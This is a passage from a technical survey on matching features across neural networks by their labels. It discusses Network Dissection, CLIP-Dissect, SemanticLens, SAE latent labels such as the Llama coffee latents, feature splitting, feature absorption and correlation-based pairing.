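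Nobody has to choose a set of top examples, so weak activations are not excluded from the start, and each description applies to one token in its context. The reward doesn't require the description to be true when read as ordinary English, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Karne cautions that, like ordinary labels, they could be accurate on the inputs they were based on but fail on others. Each description covers everything the model represents at one token, rather than what one latent responds to across many texts. One could therefore use the descriptions to compare what two models represent at the same point in a sentence, but not directly to pair a latent in one model with a latent in the other.

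## How features in different models are paired by description

To count the features that two models share, researchers have to decide which labels in one model's list correspond to which labels in the other's. They have done this in several ways, from looking at pictures of neurons to computing the similarity of descriptions. These methods differ in how strict their criteria for a match are, and some don't count pairs of features at all.

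### Recognition by a researcher

The simplest method is to study a feature closely in one network and then recognise it in others. Olah and colleagues did this with curve detectors, starting with the image classifier InceptionV1. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate the neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most strongly. The neurons respond to artificial curves in the expected orientation but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Rotating a photograph weakens one detector's activation and strengthens that of the detector for the next orientation. The other three arguments concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use the detectors as expected, and neurons whose weights the researchers set by hand behaved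 much like the originals.

All of this evidence comes from InceptionV1. For AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, Olah and colleagues give only pictures of the neurons. The same is true of their other example, high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. They add that the features also form in classifiers trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They count networks that contain the feature, not pairs of neurons.

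They hedged the claim, writing that they had not compared networks enough to give confident answers and that universal low-level features might turn out to be the exception. They thought researchers should ideally show that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same weights connect those features across several layers.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a follow-up in the same series, supplied some of this evidence. It shows individual neurons from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 beside their most similar counterparts in InceptionV1. All of them lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. The researchers also decomposed the detectors' incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and found, as in InceptionV1, one component for high frequencies and one for low frequencies in each network. So the detectors are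 built similarly and look similar. The paper describes how later layers use them only for InceptionV1.

Someone who has studied a feature closely can reject a match that a short label would allow. Olah and colleagues don't count neurons that use curves to detect circles or spirals as curve detectors, although "curves" would fairly describe what those neurons respond to. But studying every neuron in a network this closely would take far too long.

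### A fixed list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of features in image networks by choosing every label from a fixed list. They assembled Broden, a collection of images annotated with 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

Each unit in these networks produces a map of activations over the image. For unit $k$, the method finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ where the activation reaches this level, and $L_c(x)$ the region annotated with concept $c$. The score, called intersection over union, is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers,

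$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit with a score above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector of that concept. If it scores above 0.04 for several concepts, only the one with the highest score counts. The result for a layer is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its units detect. For example, a layer with ten dog detectors and one lamp detector has two unique detectors.

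The threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 9,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400/9,600, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a dog detector. Yet 60% of its region lies outside the dogs, and it misses more than 95% of the dog pixels. A unit in another network could get the same label by covering an entirely different 400 dog pixels. Bau and colleagues wanted to rank networks, and they report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking.

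Bau and colleagues also retrained AlexNet from three other random starts and found similar numbers of unique detectors each time. They connect this with earlier findings that separately trained networks converge. But two networks with 50 unique detectors each could share all 50 concepts or none, so counting label matches would require comparing the lists of concepts.

Even when a concept is on both lists, the units labeled with it may be rather different. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) group detectors from five networks by object. They note that detectors for the same object category vary in visual appearance, both within and across networks. They also point out a unit that responds to both horses and dogs. Because each unit keeps only one label, two nearly identical units of this kind could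 be labeled "horse" in one network and "dog" in another, and label matching would miss the pair.

Zhou and colleagues took a copy of AlexNet that had learned to classify objects and continued its training on places, so they knew which units corresponded before and after. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their labels. The other 117 got new ones, such as a unit whose label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, but most of the new concepts resembled the old ones in some way. The two concepts had similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31, and no clear similarity in only 8. A difference in labels therefore doesn't show how different two units are.

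Matching by description can also miss information that two models share. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of one layer in a copy of AlexNet trained on places. The rotated layer contained the same information as the original, since the next layer can undo the rotation, but it had 80% fewer unique detectors. Comparing unit labels would therefore make the two versions seem to have few concepts in common.

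Researchers still use Network Dissection, and not only for single units. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use it to label learned directions. They call this a best-effort approach because the annotations are limited. They test influence on the network's predictions separately.

### An open vocabulary

A fixed list leaves out any concept that nobody thought to include, and adding one to Broden requires annotating more images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this annotation by using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Besides CLIP, the method needs only the network, a set of images and a list of words, normally the 20,000 most common in English.

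CLIP first measures how well each word fits each image. The method then records how strongly a neuron responds to each image, and looks for the word that best fits the images with the strongest responses. In its basic form, the score of word $t$ for neuron $k$ is

$$\log p(t \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most, CLIP supplies the probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for words that fit most images anyway. The version that worked best lets an image belong to $B_k$ to a degree. The neuron's label is the word with the highest score.

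Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. To compare two networks this way, one would count the words that occur as labels in both. But a neuron's label also depends on the images and word list used to produce it. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of an image classifier, where the correct label is the class name. On one measure, the similarity between the label and the class name was 0.53 with a list of 20,000 words and 0.42 with a list of 3,000. It was 0.37 with the longer list and images from a different collection. Both networks therefore need the same word list and images, or differences between these inputs will look like differences between the networks.

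With a longer list, similar features can again get different labels, a problem that Bau and colleagues had reduced by merging synonyms. If one network has a neuron labelled "dog" and the other has one labelled "puppy", counting identical words treats them as different features.

### Similarity of descriptions

Exact matching works even less well for free-text labels, since labeling the same latent twice often produces different wording. The alternative is to score how similar two descriptions are and accept pairs above some threshold.

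*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) uses a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well a description based on images matches one based on text. Under the model's instructions, a specific instance of a concept fully matches the concept, so "dog species" and "dog" score 1.0. A dog and a dog's tongue score about 0.7, and a chihuahua and a malamute about 0.5.

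Under these instructions, "chihuahua" and "malamute" both match "dog" perfectly but don't match each other. If one model has twenty latents for individual breeds and another has one latent for dogs, the models could have twenty matches or one, depending on whether a latent may have several partners. Researchers who report the number of matches should therefore state which rule they used.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses another judge to grade a predicted description of a latent against a reference description of the same latent. Under its instructions, "jazz musicians and concerts" scores 4 out of 5 against "references to music", and the judge should choose 5 when it is unsure between 4 and 5. This leniency is easier to justify when both descriptions are of the same latent than in a search for pairs, which has to establish whether two latents represent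 the same thing.

Embeddings make it possible to compare thousands of features without a judge. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, apply them to image networks. For each neuron they collect about 30 images that activate it strongly, crop them to the relevant part, and average the embeddings. This gives each neuron one vector $\vartheta$. They compare a network $M$ with a network $N$ by finding the most similar neuron in $N$ for every neuron in $M$, and averaging the similarities,

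$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|V_M|} \sum_{\vartheta \in V_M} \max_{\vartheta' \in V_N} \cos(\vartheta, \vartheta'),$$

where $V_M$ and $V_N$ are the two sets of vectors. The result is an average similarity, not a number of shared features, and several neurons in $M$ can have the same partner in $N$. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose that $M$ has only a dog neuron, while $N$ has a dog neuron with a similarity of 0.9 to it and a harp neuron with a similarity of 0.2. Then $S_{M \to N}$ is 0.9, but $S_{N \to M}$ is 0.55.

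For these comparisons, Dreyer and colleagues used embeddings from a third model, DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text. The method still belongs with label matching because it pairs neurons whose strongest examples have similar embeddings, without checking whether both neurons respond to the same images.

One comparison involves two versions of the classifier ResNet50, one trained for much longer than the other. Both have neurons for birds. The version with less training has a neuron for mop-like textures, which it uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. The version with more training has a neuron specifically for the Komondor. The example images make this difference easy to see, but an average over all neurons would hide it.

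Dreyer and colleagues also assign word labels and count the neurons with each label. In the last layer of the version with more training, 146 of the 2,048 neurons are labeled "dog", so the label alone can't identify which of them corresponds to a dog neuron in another network. They also caution that features with similar meanings may not have similar functions. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are close in the embedding space, but a classifier that must distinguish the two animals may use them very differently.

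### Searching for a known feature

Researchers often start with a feature reported in one model and look for it in another, as Ronge and colleagues did when they tested findings about Claude on Llama 3.1. In such cases, the feature's label serves as a search query.

SemanticLens can search an image network for neurons that match a query. It embeds the query with a version of CLIP and ranks the neurons by their vectors' similarity to the query minus their similarity to an empty query. When Dreyer and colleagues searched for "person", the top two results were a neuron for hijabs and one for people with dark skin. Both are relevant, but neither is a neuron for people in general. If another network had a general person neuron, it would be misleading to report that both networks have a "person" feature.

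*ConceptViz* (2025) presents a similar tool for language models. It embeds the query and the written labels of latents from many SAEs, then ranks all the labels by similarity to the query. It counts how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 labels come from each SAE, and recommends the SAEs with high counts at all three cutoffs. A highly ranked SAE has many labels close to the query, but this could be because it splits one topic into many narrow latents. Users can also inspect activations and steer with a latent to test a result before relying on it.

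A ranked search always returns a top result, even if the model has nothing like the feature, so reporting that a feature is absent requires a minimum similarity. Dreyer and colleagues set such a minimum when labelling neurons, and they report that no neuron in the network they studied encodes the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. Searches also run in only one direction. They can show that known features have counterparts in a second model, but not how much else that model represents, so they can't measure what share of its features the two models have in common.

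### Reading one model's feature with another model's verbaliser

In a natural language autoencoder, the model that writes the descriptions is called the verbaliser. It was trained on whole activation vectors, but it can also describe the decoder direction of a latent. A 2026 forum post describes an attempt to do this across models by giving features from Qwen2.5-7B to a verbaliser for Gemma-3-27B.

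The author picked 45 latents on varied topics, such as war, music and cooking, from an SAE on layer 20 of the Qwen model. Qwen and Gemma have different activation spaces, so the author fitted a linear map from this layer to layer 41 of the Gemma model, using the models' average activations on 1,000 sentences and holding out a fifth of the sentences for testing. On the held-out sentences, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.868 to Gemma's real activations. The Gemma verbaliser then described the 45 mapped directions, and a Qwen verbaliser described the originals.

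If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between Gemma's description of feature $i$ and Qwen's description of feature $j$, the author's measure for feature $i$ is

$$\text{lift}_i = c_{ii} - \frac{1}{44}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}.$$

Subtracting the average similarity to the other 44 descriptions removes similarity that comes only from the verbalisers' set style of writing. The mean lift was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.21. It rose to 0.21 (0.16 to 0.26) when the author mixed each mapped direction with an average Gemma activation, to make it more like the vectors the verbaliser was trained on. The post's summary describes the 0.21 as a gain over random directions, but by the author's own definition it is a gain over descriptions of other features.

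This is an exploratory result from one pair of models. The test was also fairly easy because the topics were so varied that a description of a cooking feature mostly had to be closer to cooking than to war or music. One latent labeled "food and recipes" turned into a feature for preparing mushrooms, which the measure could still score as a success. The experiment also used no latents from Gemma. A linear map sends every Qwen direction to some direction in Gemma's space, whether or not Gemma uses that direction. The experiment suggests that some of a feature's meaning survives the mapping, but it doesn't identify a matching feature in Gemma.

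### Pairing by label and describing pairs by label

Many studies of shared features include labels but do not use them to find pairs. Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues (2024) pair latents by their activations. So does *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which repeatedly pairs the two unmatched latents with the highest correlation. A looser version lets several latents share a partner. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also pairs concepts from two image networks by correlation, then uses a vision-language model to describe the differences.

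Other researchers train one set of features for several models, so they don't need to pair separate latents. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), a latent labelled "cardinal numbers" activates on words such as "two" and "three" in three language models, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.85, which doesn't depend on the label. Ognev and colleagues likewise label latents that their shared SAE has already learned. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains one set of features on two models' activations and then has a language model describe each feature. Features whose descriptions score below 0.8 on detection count as uninterpretable, but the researchers note that these may still be valid patterns that are hard to put into words.

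The objection that one label can cover different features applies mainly to studies that pair features by label. In those studies, an overly broad label creates a false match, a poorly worded label misses a real one, and a feature that nobody can describe can't be matched. If a study pairs features by their activations, a bad label misleads readers about what the two features have in common but doesn't change the number of pairs.

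Pairing features by activation can also miss matches. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* points out that if one network represents dogs' ears and snouts with a single concept and another uses two, the best correlation would be low, although both networks encode the same information. Labels that mention ears and snouts might reveal the connection.

### The case for labels

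Labels take little time to produce and even less to reuse. CLIP-Dissect labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Once labels are public, anyone can search them without running the model. This matters most for models whose developers publish feature descriptions but keep the weights private, because outsiders can't compare the activations of those models with those of their own.

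Comparing activations also requires inputs that both models can process. For language models, this means running both on the same text and aligning their tokens, as the crosscoder researchers had to do. Labels can be compared even when they come from different texts and tokenizers. They also link separately trained SAEs, whose latents have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes.

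Matching by label has the greatest advantage across modalities. An image classifier and a text-only language model have no inputs in common. Captioned photographs could provide matched pairs, but a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. The classifier's label "dog" can be compared directly with the language model's label "references to dogs". Even when activations are available, labels can narrow thousands of latents to a few dozen candidates, which researchers can then test on the same inputs.

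## What a single label can merge

Labels can narrow thousands of latents to a few candidates, but those candidates can still differ in many ways. Ronge and colleagues examined such differences within one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public collection of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 latents each. The language model o4-mini wrote the labels, and more than 150 of them mention coffee.

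One of these latents, in layer 18, is labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and behaves much as that label suggests. It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese versions of the same passage. Its activation also rose across four groups of sentences, from those about physics and beetles to those about cappuccino. When Ronge and colleagues steered with it at a coefficient of 2 (adding twice its direction), the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Other latents with similar labels behaved quite differently.

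### Three latents with the same label

Three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee". On a long sentence about a barista, the first two activated on coffee terms and the words around them. The latent in layer 29 did not, even though the sentence contains the word "coffee". That word is usually a single token, and this latent responds to a different token, "coff", which begins words such as "coffeeshop" and "coffin".

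The latents also had different effects when used for steering. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the prompt "My favorite drink is" and steered with each latent at several strengths.

| Coefficient | Latent in layer 6 | Latent in layer 19 | Latent in layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margaritas, then coffee drinks | Margaritas | Margaritas |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over | Fluent text about coffee | Margaritas |
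| 10 | Unconnected coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments of words | Unconnected words, such as "beans" and "shops" | Fluent text about coffee |

Some of this difference probably comes from the layers rather than the latents. Ronge and colleagues found that steering tends to make the model's behaviour chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. The table fits that pattern, so the latents in layers 6 and 19 could still represent the same feature. The evidence that the latent in layer 29 is different comes mainly from its activations.

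Steering in the opposite direction provides further evidence. Given a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unsteered model continued with "coffin". With the layer 29 latent at a coefficient of −20, it wrote "casket" instead, so steering removed the word but kept the idea. On the drinks prompt, though, the same latent made the model write about coffee, presumably because "coffee" is the most likely word beginning with "coff" in that context. A researcher who checked the label only with that prompt would have accepted it.

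Ronge and colleagues single out these three latents, but their full list of coffee labels contains other repetitions. Four latents, in layers 16, 28, 29 and 31, have the label "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments", and three have "references to coffee and its cultural significance".

### Five latents in one layer

Comparing latents within one layer removes the effect of depth. Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee or coffee culture. For each latent, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms that fit its label particularly well, such as "barista" and "coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafes and coffee culture". They then measured the activation of all five latents on all fifty terms, rescaled the activations so that latents with large values would not dominate, and summed them within each set of ten.

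If the labels capture what distinguishes the latents, each latent should have the highest total for its own terms. Those totals lie on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Latent's label (shortened) | Wine and coffee terms | General coffee terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Cultural terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
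| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only the general terms and the café terms activated their own latent more than the other latents. If the top latent in each column were picked at random, two or more of the five would be correct about 26% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the labels distinguish the latents.

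The test is somewhat unfair to the labels, though. "Coffee as ritual" belongs to the cultural set, but it also mentions coffee, so the general latent should respond to it too. Many of the terms are also isolated words, without the context that some latents need to activate. The "wine and coffee" latent, for example, activates on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Its label names two common drinks but omits the phrases that trigger it.

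Steering reveals differences between the latents that the term sets don't show. With the drinks prompt and a coefficient of 2, the general, experience and café latents all made the model say that it usually drinks its coffee black. At 20, the café latent produced a story about working on a laptop at a local café, which fits its label. The "wine and coffee" latent led to answers about water at 5 and about wine and beer at 10, but not about coffee. The latent for coffee's cultural significance produced increasingly garbled text about tea estates and grades of tea leaf at 20 and 30, though nothing in its label suggests tea.

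Some effects of steering are hard to explain from any label. Steering with a latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, not a pigeon, at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. Steering with a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. The change to soccer may mean little, because each result is a single short continuation. Ronge and colleagues print two unsteered continuations of the drinks prompt, and even these differ after the first sentence.

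### Differences that disappear in a label

Labels can merge features that differ in several distinct ways, and the coffee study has examples of most of them.

A label may not show whether a feature responds to a concept or to a piece of a word. The "coff" latent is one example. Another latent is labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" but also activates on "morsel" and "morals". When Ronge and colleagues asked the steered model for a country in North Africa, it answered Morocco instead of Algeria, as the label predicts. When they prompted it with "My day starts", it wrote repeatedly about the morning.

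Labels also often omit the context that a feature needs. A latent in layer 17 whose label mentions coffee's origins activates on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The general coffee latent in layer 18 needs so little context that it activates on part of the nonsense string "njowdcoffeekd". Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. The label "typos" would wrongly include the misspelt prose and leave out division by zero. They settled on errors in code only after trying several kinds of example.

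Features can differ in breadth too. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of Claude. The smallest, with about 1 million latents, has one "San Francisco" latent. It splits into two in the SAE with 4 million latents, and into eleven more specific ones in the SAE with 34 million. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. The narrow latents point in similar directions to the original and have related meanings, so they could easily all get the same short label.

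Researchers choose the size of the SAE, which partly determines how finely features split. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. Rarer concepts usually need a larger SAE. So two teams studying the same model with SAEs of different sizes could find different numbers of "San Francisco" latents.

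A feature may also have exceptions that its label doesn't mention. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes how this happens in SAEs and calls it feature absorption. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may stay inactive on a particular word, such as "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over its role.

Absorption follows from the training objective, which penalises large latent activations as well as reconstruction error. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at full strength on the word "short". An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs the model's activations exactly, with latent activations that add up to 2. If the latent for "short" instead has a direction of length 1 halfway between the two, it can produce the same reconstruction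 alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Training favours this second solution because the total activation is lower. The S latent then becomes inactive on "short", but "words beginning with S" still describes it well on nearly every other word. An SAE for another model may have an S latent with the same label but different exceptions.

Some units respond to several things, and the label mentions only one of them or none. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is also active on photographic exposure, and steering against it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, a method for labelling neurons in image networks. It captions the images that most activate a neuron, has a language model summarise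 the captions, and generates new images to choose among the summaries. When a neuron has several meanings, or none that people can recognise, the method sometimes gives it a generic label such as "patterned items". Two neurons might share that label only because the method could not describe either of them.

A label can also be so common that matching by it is nearly useless. Bai and colleagues labelled neurons in a ResNet-50 network that classifies satellite photographs by land cover. The word "fishing" appeared in the labels of 41.65% of the neurons in the last block of layers, or about 850 of 2,048. Removing all these neurons did not change the network's accuracy in any class. The word may have appeared so often because the images used for labelling included many ordinary photographs, which differ from the satellite images the network classifies.

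Two features with the same label may also belong to different stages of processing. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares SAE latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. A latent in layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent in layer 4 specialises in evidence in court. Features can also go from narrow to broad. One latent in layer 0 covers organisations with "Life" in their names, and another covers terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either is active, a latent for the word "Life" in the next layer is almost always active too. "Evidence" or "Life" would be a reasonable label at every stage, but it wouldn't show how much of the context the model has already taken into account.

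Finally, labels don't show how often a feature is active. One latent in layer 15 of Llama is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", yet it activates on 96.67% of all tokens. Another, in layer 30, is labeled as being about accountability in institutions and activates on 93.88%. Their strongest activations may fit these labels, but the labels would leave out nearly everything else about them. A latent in another model that activated only on discussions of the climate could have the same label as the layer 15 latent.

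### How closely similar labels track similar behaviour

Bai and colleagues tested label similarity more generally, using 500 random pairs of neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier. For each pair, they compared the ten images that most activated each neuron, and separately compared the neurons' labels using CLIP embeddings. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.44, so similar labels tended to go with similar images, but a linear relationship with one accounts for only about 19% of the variation in the other ($0.44^2 \approx 0.19$).

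The result is hard to extend to other features. Each neuron in that layer stands for one class, such as a breed of dog, so it should be easier to label than most neurons. Random pairs are also mostly unrelated, while label matching depends on the few pairs with nearly identical labels. And since the test used only the top ten images, it did not cover weaker activations.

Vague labels distort such comparisons further. Bai and colleagues compared labels from three automated methods with human descriptions of 103 neurons in another network, ResNet-152. They also gave every neuron the same label, "depictions". On all three measures of text similarity, "depictions" was closer on average to the human descriptions than any method's labels were. On one measure, its average similarity to the human descriptions was 0.25, while different people's descriptions of the same neuron averaged only 0.12 similarity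 to each other.

Balcells and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and measured how similarly pairs of latents in adjacent layers activated, using correlation, the Jaccard index and two other measures. For the Jaccard index, they counted a latent as active only when it reached 20% of its maximum activation. They then listed random pairs at many levels of similarity, with labels written by GPT-3.5. The table shows some of the more informative pairs.

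| Similarity of activations | Label in the earlier layer | Label in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.21 | technology-related terms and concepts | terms related to digital technologies, tools, and platforms |
| Jaccard 0.21 | phrases related to inclusion, encompassing everything or everyone | phrases emphasizing inclusivity and unity |
| Jaccard 0.49 | words related to seriousness or urgency | words related to seriousness and urgency |
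| Correlation 0.76 | technical terms and jargon related to various fields or professions | musical elements, such as instruments and music genres |
| Jaccard 0.92 | terms related to financial derivatives | terms related to financial derivatives |
| Correlation 0.98 | proper nouns of people's names | the name "Don" in various contexts |
| Jaccard 0.98 | questions or debates revolving around specific topics | phrases indicating doubt or uncertainty |

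The two labels about seriousness differ only in "or" versus "and", but the latents were both active on fewer than half of the tokens on which at least one was active. Any reasonable method of comparing labels would accept this pair. It might well reject the last pair in the table, whose latents were active on almost exactly the same tokens.

The same study has an even clearer example of a match that comparing labels would miss. A latent for panic in layer 0 has a counterpart in each of the next five layers, with a correlation of at least 0.97 at every step. The six labels refer, in order, to panic and anxiety, intense fear or alarm, the word "panic", fear or distress, urgency or crisis, and the concept of panic. Someone comparing the first and fifth labels would probably not guess that the latents were related.

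Balcells and colleagues set a correlation threshold for deciding which latents pass unchanged from one layer to the next. An experimenter looked at random pairs of latents whose activations had a given correlation, read their labels, and judged whether the two seemed to mean the same thing. The experimenter then tried higher or lower correlations depending on the answer, and settled on about 0.95. So the meanings seemed equivalent only when the activations were nearly the same. But because the procedure chose pairs by their activations, the experimenter would rarely have seen two unrelated latents with similar labels, so the result doesn't show that similar labels guarantee similar activations.

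Song and colleagues also matched features first and then compared their labels in their 2025 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained SAEs repeatedly on the same model's activations and paired latents from different runs by their decoder directions. For one common type of SAE, the average similarity of the paired directions was 0.80 out of 1. Greater similarity between paired latents was strongly associated with more similar explanations. This is encouraging for labels, but it mainly concerns whether the same feature gets a similar label. A test of whether a label picks out one feature would start from pairs with the same label and check how many also match in direction or activation.

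### Wrong labels and coarse labels

Some of these failures come from wrong labels, which are false of at least one of the two features. A better labeller can correct these, but it may still give the same coarse label to two features that behave differently, because a short description can be true of both.

"References to coffee" is a wrong label for the "coff" latent, so the best-known case in the coffee study is really an example of an incorrect label rather than a coarse one. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes when labeling GPT-2's latents. It labeled one latent "words related to padding or cushioning", but Balcells and colleagues found from the top examples that the latent responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Its counterpart in the next layer, with a correlation of 0.99, has a label about objects with flat surfaces. They noticed such errors because the two latents had different labels despite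 their similar activations.

Another way to find labeling errors is to keep testing alternatives. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose new labels for a neuron in an image network, then generates pictures of each proposal and measures how strongly the neuron responds. One neuron first labeled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting. The last step is to produce a broader label that covers the best proposals, such as "physical exercise". Such a label may be more accurate than "pool table", but unrelated neurons are also more likely to share it.

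It isn't always possible to tell whether a label is wrong or too coarse. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the "exposure" latent may combine several human concepts, that its label may be wrong, or that the steering may have failed. The five latents in layer 18 probably involve both wrong and coarse labels.

The coffee study also can't show how common these problems are. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive or representative, and they picked examples to illustrate their points. They also describe several latents that matched their labels well, including ones for regret, for hypothetical phrases such as "would have", and for lists. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern in safety-critical settings. That is reasonable for safety, but counting shared features requires knowing how often labels fail.

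### From one model to two

All the comparisons of labels with behaviour in this section took place within single models. They are still relevant to matching across models, because they show that a label often leaves several candidates and gives no way to choose among them. Suppose that a second model, like Llama, has four latents with the label "references to coffee and coffee-related establishments". Matching by label alone accepts all 16 pairs. If each latent has exactly one true counterpart in the other model, only 4 of the 16 are correct. In general, if one model has $m$ latents with a label and the other has $n$, and each latent can have at most one true counterpart, the share of correct pairs is at most

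$$\frac{\min(m,n)}{mn} = \frac{1}{\max(m,n)}.$$

Requiring each latent to have only one partner would reduce the number of pairs to four, but the label would not determine which four.

Comparisons within one model also hold many things constant. The latents in layer 18 come from the same SAE and the same text, and the same language model labelled them. Two models may differ in all these respects, as well as in their training data and the languages they handle well. Each of these differences can also cause features with the same label to differ.

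However, the failure rate within one layer would be a poor estimate of the rate between models. Learning exactly the same latent twice wouldn't improve an SAE's reconstruction, so two latents in one layer with similar labels are likely to differ in some way. Two models, by contrast, can each learn the same coffee feature. Comparisons between adjacent layers have the opposite bias, because the residual stream can carry a feature forward almost unchanged, as it apparently did with panic.

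## Comparing same-label features by when they activate

If two models each have a latent labelled "references to coffee", researchers can run both models on the same text and check whether the latents are active at the same points. This test doesn't use the labels, so it can reject a pair with identical labels or match latents whose labels differ.

### Measuring the correlation

The researchers line up the two models' tokens and record both latents' activations at each position. If the activations on token $t$ are $a_t$ and $b_t$, with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ over the whole corpus, the Pearson correlation is

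$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

This is the formula from simulation scoring, with a second latent's activations in place of the predictions.

In the invented example below, all three latents are labeled "references to coffee", and both models split the sentence into the same ten tokens.

| Token | Model A | Model B, drink latent | Model B, trade latent |
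|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drank | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| black | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| while | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| futures | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| fell | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model A's latent has a correlation of 28.2 / (7.64 × 3.75) = 0.98 with the drink latent and 10 / (7.64 × 8.12) = 0.16 with the trade latent.

### Best partners and one-to-one pairs

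To count shared features, researchers compute this correlation between every latent in one model and every latent in the other, then decide which latents to pair. Suppose two latents in each model have these correlations.

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Latent A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The simplest rule matches each latent in model A with its best partner in model B, so A1 and A2 both get B1. If we start from model B instead, B1 and B2 both get A1. Several latents can therefore share a partner, and the pairs depend on which model we start from.

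A one-to-one rule uses each latent at most once. One version repeatedly pairs the two most correlated latents that remain. It pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 at only 0.1. The Hungarian algorithm instead maximises the total correlation, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, both at 0.8.

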